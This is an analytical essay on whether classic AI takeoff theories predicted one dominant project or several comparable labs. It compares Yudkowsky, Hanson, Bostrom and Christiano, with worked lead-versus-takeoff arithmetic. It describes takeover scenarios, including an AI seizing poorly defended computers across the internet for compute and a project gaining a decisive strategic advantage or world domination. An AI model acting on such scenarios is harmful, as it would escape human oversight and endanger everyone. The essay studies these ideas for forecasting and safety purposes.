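# Did pre-2020 theories of AI takeoff imply one leading project or many comparable labs?

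## The question and four patterns the AI industry could have taken

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The best-known theories of takeoff appeared between 2008 and 2019, before there was an industry selling general-purpose AI models to compare them with. Now that such an industry exists, we can ask whether each theory implied a single project far ahead or a group of labs of about equal strength. The answer depends a good deal on how we interpret what the theories were about.

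A takeoff has a speed and a location. The speed is how long it takes, and proposals range from minutes to centuries. The location is where the growth happens. In a local takeoff, one project or system outgrows the rest of the world through its own improvements. In a distributed takeoff, many firms and systems advance together and share the gains through trade, copying and leaks. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum that hosted much of the later argument, adds to the definition that the AI can control the fate of civilisation at the end of the period. This condition is better left out, because whether any one system would gain such control is part of the dispute.

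The theories come from five writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in blog posts in 2008 and a technical report in 2013 that one AI could quickly improve itself past everyone else. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied in 2008 by describing many small innovations spread across a whole economy. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world run by brain emulations, computer models of particular scanned human brains that behave as those people would. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the 2008 posts and a live debate from 2011 ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) how long a takeoff might last and whether the leading project could turn its lead into a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other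 means large enough to allow complete world domination. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that progress would be continuous, with weaker versions of each powerful system arriving first. Eric Drexler, an engineer, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI would come as a large collection of specialised services.

"Fast" and "local" are separate properties of a takeoff, though people often treat them as one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the usual reasoning for linking them. A slow takeoff leaves the outcome to the ordinary competition of companies and governments, while a sudden one leaves whoever has the first such AI in sole control. That is plausible as a tendency, but both parties to the 2008 debate described exceptions. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument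 would still hold if the burst of self-improvement lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI came into view after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Hanson expected a takeoff that was very fast but worldwide. He thought the next change in the economy's growth rate would take a few years at most and would leave output doubling every week to every month, compared with roughly every 25 years today. He expected that jump to be local only if new barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than the weaker ones that farming and industry faced.

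### Three questions inside "one or many"

"One project or many?" combines three questions: how many projects have comparable ability in the years before takeoff, which project enters takeoff first, and who holds power when takeoff is over. Answering one of these does little to answer the others.

A takeoff can be completely local even if the industry before it has no visible leader. The imaginary company with which Hanson opened the 2008 debate illustrates this, although he invented it for another purpose. UberTool Corp has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private, perhaps selling some minor patents along the way, until its costs are so low that it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson wanted to know what could persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. If the plan worked, an analyst who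 looked at the tool business a year before the burst would have seen an unremarkable firm with a few patents among many other toolmakers.

If UberTool instead sold its improved tools as it went, the mechanism and the ending would be the same, but for years beforehand the analyst would see one firm pulling away from the rest. Whether the company sells or hides its improvements is a bridging assumption, an extra premise that links a claim about takeoff to a claim about the industry before it. Another is when the improvement loop starts producing gains. A forecast about AI companies in the 2020s needs such premises because the theories are mostly about who enters takeoff first and who holds power afterwards.

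The wording of the old disagreements supports this. Hanson said he and Yudkowsky differed most on the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Such an AI would not give its makers a dominant market position before the change, so the fact that no lab dominates yet does not by itself refute the higher figure. Later in the debate, Hanson also described the end state when he took up the division of power. To a first approximation, he said, the future would hold either a "singleton", one integrated power that decides everything, or several competing powers.

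According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. One giant company or a thousand small ones could produce that four-year doubling, so the test doesn't settle how many leading projects there would be. In notes on a wiki page, *Soft-hard takeoff*, a reader guesses how Christiano gets from smooth growth to several surviving powers: he assumes the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's, and so can fight back with some effect. If that guess is right, he is assuming comparable labs before takeoff in order to argue that several powers will survive it. Evidence of close rivalry would then support his assumption, but it wouldn't show that his conclusion follows from it.

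### Four patterns

The four patterns below are forms the AI industry might have taken in the years before takeoff. They are a later reader's categories, not the theorists' own, and each is familiar from some other business.

One clear leader means the best project can do things no other project will match for a long time. In the 1960s, IBM sold so many more mainframe computers than anyone else that the press called its competitors the seven dwarfs. But IBM still had to answer to customers, courts and governments, so it was far from having what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

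In an industry with a few close rivals, each can soon match whatever the best of them does, and all other firms are well behind. Airbus and Boeing have been such rivals in large passenger jets since the late 1990s.

In an industry of many specialised suppliers, no single firm makes the whole product. A Dell computer in the 1990s, for example, might have had an Intel processor, a Microsoft operating system and a Seagate disk drive. A supplier can nearly monopolise its own niche, as Intel and Microsoft did, and still depend on all the others. In 2008 Hanson gave two reasons why this arrangement restrains a winner. When firms need inputs from one another, the winner's suppliers gain along with it, and when each firm can adapt to its own niche, they may all survive.

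The remaining pattern is scattered small projects, in which many teams, mostly short of money, use different methods and are often unsure who is ahead. Powered flight was like this in the early 1900s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but many people in Europe did not believe it until Wilbur Wright demonstrated their airplane in France in 1908.

An industry can move from one pattern to another, as computing did when it went from IBM's dominance to the divided PC business in about two decades. It can also fit two patterns at once, with a few close rivals at the top and many small projects below them. It is therefore more useful to ask how close the best labs are to each other than how many labs there are.

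### Close in time, or close in ability

The distance between two projects can be measured as a time lead or a capability gap. The time lead is how many months the second project needs to match what the first can do now. The capability gap is how much more the first project can do than the second at a given time. In a slow-changing industry, a firm can be years behind on a design and lose few customers because the capability gap is small. When progress is fast, even a short time lead can create a large gap.

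*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains how steady progress can look sudden, using the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts very low and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a third-tier journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. We can extend the example by adding a second lab on the same curve, always exactly one year behind, so that the leader's system always has three times the IQ of the follower's. Nobody outside the field would notice the difference between the labs in the early years, but later the same one-year gap would separate a system that transforms society from one that does not.

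If progress speeds up, as one would expect when AI does more of the research, the ratio between the labs' abilities grows as well. If ability triples every *d* months and the second lab is *L* months behind, the leader's system is 3^(*L*/*d*) times as able. With a six-month lead, that is about 1.7 times when tripling takes a year and 27 times when tripling takes two months. Whether a six-month gap is reassuring or alarming therefore depends on the rate of progress. In a takeoff, the lead matters in proportion to the takeoff's length.

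Hanson's 2008 list of things that make one competitor beat the others was about the capability gap. He asked how much better the best firm would be than the average, the second best or the worst, and those are different quantities. On his account, adding competitors brings the best nearer to the second best and takes it further from the average. A crowded field could then be very close at the top and very unequal overall. (Yudkowsky complained about the title of that post, "Friendliness Factors", and said it should have been "Local vs. Global Takeoff", "global" being his word for the distributed kind.)

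### The field from 2017 to 2020

Two surveys show who was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) just before the present industry took shape. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to list every active AGI project, defining AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. It found 45 projects in 30 countries. An update, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72 in 37 countries.

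The field hardly grew in those three years, even though the second total is 60% higher than the first. For the update, the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and they took tips from readers. These new methods produced 26 of the 39 projects that were new to the list. When the researchers recounted 2017 with the better search, they found 70 projects in 36 countries, and 57 of those projects were still active in 2020. Nearly all the projects Baum had missed were small, and he seems to have found every large one.

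The 72 projects involved 37 countries, counting partner organisations and branch offices, but their lead institutions were in 23. The United States had 32 projects, China five and Britain four. Of the 72, 39 were based at least in part in private companies, and 15 were based in universities. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign in public sources that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they said a secret programme would not have shown up.

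Most of these efforts were tiny. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer and another 23 had between five and fifteen, together almost three-quarters of the list. Thirteen were medium-sized and two somewhat larger. Four had roughly fifty people or more: DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI in San Francisco; and Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both in Lausanne. The two Lausanne projects were attempts to simulate brains on computers, though neither set out to copy a particular person's brain.

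Judging by headcount, the field in 2020 consisted mostly of small, scattered projects, with a few large ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not claim to measure how much the projects differed in ability. They used staff numbers as a rough proxy for the capacity to build AGI and warned that it might be misleading. They thought it possible that a few projects accounted for much of the progress.

More importantly, the surveys left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless the project said it was trying to build AGI. There was too much deep learning work to survey project by project, and it would have dominated the results. The rule was reasonable for the surveys' purpose, but it put Google Brain in an appendix as a group focused on narrow AI. Google Brain researchers had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network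 design behind today's language models. Anthropic is missing because it did not exist until 2021. The surveys are a good record of which groups had said they were trying to build AGI, but a much weaker guide to which were ahead or soon would be.

The argument for one of the theories started from a scattered field of AI designs. In December 2008, Yudkowsky looked over the designs presented at AGI conferences and found it very hard to imagine any two of those systems directly exchanging what they had learned. He reasoned that if they could not share improvements, whatever one system gained by improving itself would stay with that system.

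## Local fast takeoff: one project improves itself past the rest

The incompatibility of AI designs was one premise of Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff. He also held that AI research was missing only a few deep insights, that good algorithms mattered more than powerful computers, and that above some threshold an AI's improvements to itself would lead to further improvements. These premises are spread across the posts, the live debate and the technical report in the book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, and he never set them out as a numbered proof.

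In the live debate, Yudkowsky separated two questions that he thought Hanson was conflating: whether anyone could write a program that learns and invents far faster than people do, and whether a single project would have such a program to itself. His claims about insights and hardware support the view that the program is possible and fairly cheap, while those about incompatible designs and self-improvement explain why only one project would have it.

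### A few insights and an ordinary computer

In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that AI research was about ten insights short of its goal. He doubted that the brain depends on a thousand deep mathematical principles, partly because its genetic description is so short. Human DNA comes to about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it junk by his reckoning, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to build the rest of the body as well. He reached ten by comparing what cognitive science had explained with what it had not, using Judea Pearl's work on causal reasoning as an example of one insight. He admitted that the estimate was closer to intuition than to measurement.

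Yudkowsky also compared humans with chimpanzees. The two have almost the same brain areas, and they separated about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much new machinery, yet chimpanzees do no science. He took this as a sign that a small change in a mind's design can have enormous effects. Hanson replied that chimpanzees may be limited more by poor social skills than by low intelligence, and that humans owe most of their power to what their societies have accumulated. In 2008, Yudkowsky had called the comparison only a light suggestion, because five million years is long enough for many modest changes to add up.

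His view of hardware was more extreme. In 2008 he suspected that a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as formidable as a human's if somebody knew how to write it, though he said he had no real numbers behind the estimate. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, and he thought the brain's huge number of parallel connections existed mostly to make up for that slowness. If he was right, a team trying to build AI needed very bright researchers and freedom from having to show results within two years, but not a great deal of money.

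More computing power could still set off a takeoff. In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents much more capacity. Ten thousand times the computing power might make its work only ten times faster, but that would cut fifty years to five. Every later improvement to its code would also run on all the new machines. Extra hardware would have this effect only if the AI's algorithms were already good enough to improve themselves.

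### Why improvements would stay with their inventor

AI programmers in 2008 could share data, such as a database of old chess games, but each new program had to learn from the data itself because no one sold learned knowledge in a form that another program could use. Yudkowsky expected that even two AIs running identical code would have trouble sharing what they had learned. If each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concepts about it, he wrote in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He thought programmers could get the two to exchange knowledge with a fair amount of work, but that AIs with different designs would find it easier to relearn everything from the raw data.

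Improvements to code faced the same barrier. Yudkowsky made an exception for very general algorithms, which might be well worth selling, but he argued that this trade would begin too late. To use a rival's algorithm, an AI with a different design would have to understand what the algorithm is for and how to rebuild it. An AI that can do this can also do AI research, so the takeoff should already have started by then.

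This argument's weakness is that it only addresses trade between AIs. Human engineers can read about a rival's algorithm and rebuild it in their own system long before any AI can. Yudkowsky answered that they rarely did, and that only a few algorithms had come into general use. In 2011 he compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes with each other but not with other species. That was a fair description of the AGI projects he knew. Hanson thought it described an immature field, whose designs would converge once people found out what worked.

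Yudkowsky's larger worry did not depend on this premise. Even if many AIs traded improvements throughout a takeoff, he argued, nobody could install those improvements in a human brain, so humanity would be like a country that no one can invest in. The takeoff would be distributed among AIs but, in his view, still a disaster for people. Whether AIs can share improvements therefore matters much more to whether one project or many would lead than to whether humans stay in control.

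### The threshold

The remaining premise is about what happens when an AI begins to redesign itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky explained it with a bond that pays interest. If you spend the interest, your total receipts grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, from $10 after one year to $20 after two. If you buy more bonds with it, your money grows in proportion to how much you already have, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives the exponential curve *y* = e^(*mt*). He thought human knowledge had grown roughly exponentially while the brains producing it had hardly changed. If the research also improved the researcher, he expected growth either to be faster than exponential or to die out because each improvement led to too few others.

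Yudkowsky described self-improvement with a symbol from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. A chain reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to *k* more. After *n* rounds the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^(*n*−1). For two projects with *k* at 0.95 and 1.05, the totals after ten rounds are about 8 and 12.6, and an observer would probably call them close rivals. After a hundred rounds the totals are about 20 and 2,600. Yudkowsky did not believe any such formula could predict the course of a real takeoff, since *k* would keep changing, but the example shows why he thought small differences in *k* near 1 could be decisive.

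The self-improving programs Yudkowsky knew of had all stalled. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for a machine, can optimise itself once and run perhaps 50% faster, but it gains nothing from trying again. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules for finding better rules and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky expected a more capable AI either to stall like these or to improve explosively. Steady growth at a pace humans could follow would require returns on self-improvement to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that. Evolution had reached human intelligence without any obvious slowdown, using a brain only three times as large as expected for a primate of our size.

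Hanson thought this proved too little. He imagined a start-up that tries many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all predict either very slow growth or profits in the billions. Investors would still be right to doubt the billions, because very few companies earn that much. His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to build better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's work was not recursive enough, because better tools did not change the brains of the people using them. This is a real difference, but it means neither side has a close historical precedent.

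### What Yudkowsky allowed and what he ruled out

*Permitted Possibilities and Locality* describes three ways AI might develop if the theory is right. In the one Yudkowsky feared, programmers know tricks that work but do not really understand intelligence. They build a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It crosses the threshold and improves itself to the level of a very smart human. Its fastest growth begins when it then comes to understand its own design.

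He hoped that programmers who do understand intelligence would build an AI that changes itself only when it can show that the change is safe, or at least not catastrophic. The need for precision would slow the AI's progress, while its makers' insight would speed it up.

He also allowed for an AI that does many tasks well but cannot redesign itself. In this scenario, researchers improve the AI, possibly quite smoothly and possibly all the way to average human ability. More hardware does not set off a takeoff, either because the AI already uses a huge amount or because it gains little from more. He thought this less likely, and said it would count against him "to some degree".

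Language models followed this route at least as far as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. People chose the data, design and computing power for each new model, and the models did not rewrite themselves. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this is modest evidence against his view. He ruled out the later part of the route, in which researchers push such a system past the smartest humans to a mildly superhuman level and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings or undergoing an intelligence explosion. He also ruled out a crude self-improving AI that climbs steeply to the level of a very smart human and then stops improving.

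Finally, Yudkowsky rejected what he took to be Hanson's view, while warning that he might be attacking a straw man. In this scenario, many AIs each have something like common sense in their own field, but none is better all round than a person. They trade knowledge and skills, the economy as a whole takes off, and its partners and suppliers share the gains. Yudkowsky's first objection was that a human skill draws on most of the mind, so an AI that could replace a biologist in research could also learn many other jobs. He compared a world of narrow experts to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

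Yudkowsky's other objection was that knowledge is difficult to trade, and either objection could be right without the other. If the industry consisted of a few very general AIs whose makers constantly copied one another, he would have been right about narrow experts but wrong that the difficulty of trading knowledge keeps improvements local.

### The industry before the threshold

In 2011 Yudkowsky explicitly described a small group succeeding at building AI. He said he tended to imagine AI arriving as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a team much like the would-be AGI teams of the time adds some deep new insights to what other scientists have published, works in its basement for a while, and produces an AI that can reprogram itself. He expected a one-of-a-kind prototype from a research project, perhaps with some published software inside it.

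We have to infer the structure of the rest of the industry from Yudkowsky's premises. If AI needs only a few insights and an ordinary computer, many small teams can afford to try. If their designs are incompatible, they have little reason to merge and no easy way to catch up by copying. Of the four industry patterns, only scattered small projects fits these premises, which was also what he saw around him. He did not say how long the field would stay like that, but his theory gives no reason to expect a change before one project crosses the threshold.

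In this scenario, the winner need not be visibly ahead beforehand, because the deciding insight might come late and the team might keep it secret. When someone in the 2011 audience pointed out that people have good reasons to release partial results, Yudkowsky said, to laughter, that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish, which is the same policy as UberTool's.

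This theory would predict a dominant AI company if combined with the assumptions of early sales and large gains well before takeoff, but those assumptions are not in the debate.

### A large agency with a lot of hardware

The 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* considers a different sort of winner, a large agency that uses huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. Yudkowsky still expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, but he could not rule this out. The agency's AI might at first think more slowly than a human, but he was not sure this would give people time to react. A system with poor algorithms and a lot of hardware has more to gain from every improvement to its algorithms, so building a slow AI on purpose might mean starting the takeoff with extra computing power.

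Today's frontier labs have far larger budgets than a small team in a basement, but a lab with a giant data centre could still go through a local takeoff. If hardware turns out to be essential, the likely winner becomes a large company or government instead of a small team, and the case for a threshold is largely unchanged.

Yudkowsky's report also argues that adding people helps less than one would think. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a team representing the world. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimated that the voters on a typical move had about 10^18 synapses in total, compared with Kasparov's 10^14. He attributed the result partly to poor communication. The players could exchange words, but none could copy a whole state of mind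 to a hundred others, as an AI spreading to more machines could. He also remarked that ten-person start-ups often seem about as innovative as corporations of ten thousand.

If that is right, one well-connected AI might outdo a research community with far more total brainpower, and a small team might keep up with a large one. The chess game is mixed evidence, though. Yudkowsky himself says the world team played far better than its best individual members, so having more players did help.

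### How the premises have fared

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn went through the debate book looking for predictions that later events could test. For each one, 1a3orn asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Position in the debate | Verdict in 2023 | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Entering facts by hand, as Lenat's Cyc project did, will not produce intelligence | Yudkowsky right | The route to AI |
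| AI will come before brain emulation | Yudkowsky ahead, by a little | The route to AI |
| AIs cannot easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson right | Local or distributed takeoff |
| Improvements in one project will not help others much | Hanson right | Local or distributed takeoff |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson right | The size of the winning project |
| A well-designed AI can do without most human knowledge | Unclear | Whether an isolated project can keep up |
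| AI needs a few big insights more than many small ones | Hanson ahead, on one reading | Whether a small team can leap ahead |
| Simple designs will prove very general | Yudkowsky probably never said so | Whether AIs will be specialists |

1a3orn concludes that Hanson probably did a little better than Yudkowsky, but could accept anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how one weights the topics. Yudkowsky's two losses on sharing are central to the case for a local takeoff, so they matter much more to the question of one project or many than his clearest success, on Cyc, which is almost irrelevant to it.

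Sharing became easier mainly because designs converged. By 2023 most leading systems were transformers, a type of neural network, so a better transformer could help with speech, images and text. Engineers routinely reuse what one network has learned in another. They can even average the internal settings of two image generators that share a design and training data, and get a sensible mixture. Yudkowsky had said that AIs with the same design might manage to share knowledge with some work, but he expected designs to stay different, which was his larger error.

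Still, the people doing the sharing that 1a3orn describes can stop. OpenAI, for example, did not reveal GPT-4's size, design details or training data when it released the model. Such secrecy could keep improvements inside one company even if they would work in every company's system. It is a weaker barrier than the one Yudkowsky described, because employees change jobs and competitors can guess what was withheld.

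The evidence on hardware weighs heavily against Yudkowsky's forecast of how research would proceed. 1a3orn dates the present era to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Its creators used graphics chips so that they could train a much larger network in about a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in major training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky has since said that the reliance on vast computing power reflects the limits of the researchers more than a basic fact about computer science. That could be true, since no one has shown that a 2008 desktop could not run a human-level mind. But a forecast about who will build AI first has to account for the limits of actual researchers.

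The evidence on human knowledge is harder to interpret. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as support for his view. Hanson considered it very weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools might do such things. 1a3orn adds that AIs for the more complicated games StarCraft II and Dota 2 needed human data to get started. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft player but not of OpenAI's Dota player, which learned by playing against itself from a random start, although engineers designed its rewards and scripted some of its choices. GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written. This fits Hanson's view better, but it does not rule out a basement project. In 2011 Yudkowsky had imagined his AI taking much of what it needed from the internet, and any other project's AI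 can do the same.

The last row of the table concerns a claim Yudkowsky made to the AI researcher Richard Ngo before the scoring appeared, that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. As Yudkowsky recalled it, Hanson had expected AIs to need separate training for each field. Yudkowsky said GPT-3 was both simpler and more general than he himself had predicted. 1a3orn searched the book for a prediction that simple designs would be general and did not find one. The closest is the passage about the biologist, which predicts that a human-level AI will have broad abilities but does not say that its design will be simple.

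Yudkowsky deserves some credit on breadth. A single language model can write code, translate and answer legal questions, which does not look much like the rival picture of an economy of narrow experts. But many companies have built general models. GPT-3 is evidence about how specialised AIs will be, but not about whether one developer will outgrow the others.

### Could a small group still do it?

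Christiano has criticised the small-group forecast, and his readers have disagreed about what he said. His 2022 list of disagreements with Yudkowsky mentions, in one sentence, Yudkowsky's incorrect prediction that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson and his view that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. In a separate comment, Christiano wrote that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts and that nine people taking over the world looked even less plausible than it had at the time of the debate. He said the argument was now about whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion.

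Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, first wrote that Christiano had called the forecast a failed prediction. A reader objected that "incorrectly" in Christiano's sentence applied only to the Higgs boson, and Byrnes changed his text to say that Christiano had used the forecast as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment. The reader was right. A forecast about who will start a takeoff cannot fail before a takeoff starts, but it can become less likely, and Christiano evidently thought this one had.

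In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes defends the basement scenario. He argues that today's expensive language models are the wrong kind of AI to judge it by, because they get so much of their ability from imitating human writing. Humans invented language, science and industry with nobody to imitate. Byrnes thinks they did it with a fairly simple learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that researchers will eventually find something similar. He expects it to need far less computing power than language models do. He also expects AIs built on it to be unimpressive until they are nearly complete, so that only a little more research would take them from irrelevance to superintelligence.

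This restores most of Yudkowsky's premises: a missing insight, cheap hardware and a sudden threshold. Competition among the makers of language models is then weak evidence about how a takeoff would go, since the project to worry about may be an obscure one using a different method. But this view also assumes that language models will stall before they reach takeoff themselves and won't help the large labs find the new algorithm first. Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, his argument shows that a small group could build such an AI, not that it would do so before a large lab with many more researchers looking.

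## How long a lead lasts against how long a takeoff takes

In chapters 4 and 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the leading project's lead with the length of the takeoff. If the lead is longer than the takeoff, the leading project, whether a small group or a large lab, will finish before any rival has begun. If the lead is much shorter, several projects will go through the takeoff together, and perhaps none will ever get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

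Bostrom needed to estimate the length of the lead and the length of the takeoff, not the number of strong projects. Much of the later argument has been about those two estimates.

### Three speeds

Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that uses these ranges, notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually vague. This affects any comparison between the length of a takeoff and the length of a lead, because the same events might last decades if we count from the first useful AI product, but only a year if we count from the first AI that can replace a human researcher.

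He considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. His reasoning starts from a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's crossover is the point after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. If recalcitrance stays constant from then on, growth becomes exponential, because each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. If improvements get harder quickly enough, growth can still slow down. The crossover plays a similar role to Yudkowsky's threshold, but progress could be gradual on both sides of it.

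Katja Grace (2014) argued in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group, that most of a system's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. This argument is more convincing if the outside help consists of published research and better chips than if it comes from the project's own engineers, who can keep their work private. If Grace is right, Bostrom's theory should lead us to expect close rivals before the crossover, even if one project leaves all the others behind afterwards.

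### Past races

Bostrom took his estimate of the lead from earlier technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and space flight. In his examples, the runner-up was between a few months and a few years behind. Four contests between the United States and the Soviet Union give an idea of the range:

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
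| Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 20 February 1962 | 10 months |

In a fast takeoff, a project with any of these leads would finish within days, while its closest rival was still months away from starting. In a takeoff lasting thirty years, a follower could still compete even if it were four years behind, the gap between the first two fission bombs. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could produce either one leading project or several comparable ones. A ten-month lead is longer than a six-month takeoff but only a sixth as long as a five-year one.

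These races are a limited guide to AI because they were between two governments, which could spend enormous sums and, unlike companies, could not easily hire each other's engineers. Grace listed the gaps between modern software projects as a subject for research, and asked whether ideas spread because engineers talk to one another or change jobs. We can now use public tests to estimate those gaps for AI models.

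A project can also have a lead without having a decisive strategic advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not take over the world. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought it might have bombed Soviet cities and then built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

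Bostrom thought a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a group of humans to use that advantage to form a singleton, partly because it might be willing to take more risk. A government would probably refuse a gamble with equal chances of world domination and destruction, but an AI with different values might accept it.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The earlier calculation with tripling also works with doubling. If ability doubles every *D* months and the follower stays *L* months behind, the leader is *L*/*D* doublings ahead, so its ability is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's.

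| Time for ability to double | Gap with a one-month lead | Gap with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.12 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times |
| 1 week | 20 times | 67 million times |

It is unclear what "eight times as able" means for a mind, so these numbers are easiest to interpret as productivity, or how much useful work each project could do with the same money.

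If a takeoff consists of *N* doublings of ability spread evenly over *T* months, a project with a lead of *L* months finishes with 2^(*NL*/*T*) times its rival's ability, provided that *L* is no longer than *T*. Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand. If they take five years, a project with a six-month lead finishes with twice its rival's ability. If they take one year, it finishes with 32 times as much. If they take six months or less, the leader finishes before its rival has started, with about a thousand times as much.

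Progress may also speed up during the takeoff. If the leader's first doubling in ability takes six months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, then after six months the leader is twice as able as a rival that is just starting, six months behind. Just over five months later, the leader has completed four doublings and the rival has not quite completed its first. The gap is now more than eightfold, although the time lead is still six months and both are in the middle of their takeoffs. Bostrom likewise argued that a second project could start its takeoff before the first had finished and still be far inferior when the first reached superintelligence.

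All these calculations assume that the projects have equal resources, neither copies the other, and nobody interferes. With unequal resources, the time lead will change. If two projects start level, but one doubles its ability every five months and the other every six, after five years the first will have doubled twelve times and the second ten. The faster project will then be four times as able and a year ahead. Grace remarks that consistently faster progress is a bit like a sudden jump, since presumably something valuable changed when it began.

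Copying shortens the lead, but Bostrom doubted that it would always be quick enough to matter. Even a project that watched the leader closely might need months to change its approach. A member of the reading group asked why the follower could not just run the leader's code. Another replied that the follower might take a while to accept that its own technology would not overtake the leader's, and that the code might need different computing resources. A delay of a few months would keep the follower from catching up in a fast takeoff, but probably not in one that lasted several years.

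### Project size and governments

The gap a project needs depends on its starting size. In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which is a little over thirteen doublings. By the formula above, a project with a six-month lead would have such a gap if ability doubled about every two weeks. With a two-year lead, doubling every eight weeks would be enough.

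Christiano thought a jump of this size was conceivable but unlikely, because a technology is more useful the more widely its owners can deploy it. A small group therefore normally sells or leases its invention, and larger groups then overtake it. One reader objected that a project would not need half the world economy, because controlling the northern hemisphere's armed forces might be enough, and that it could steal wealth instead of earning it. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs.

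He took more seriously the possibility that the value of different resources could change abruptly. If AI research suddenly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then have 90%. He thought this was not too likely, and it would require the rest of the world not to see the change coming.

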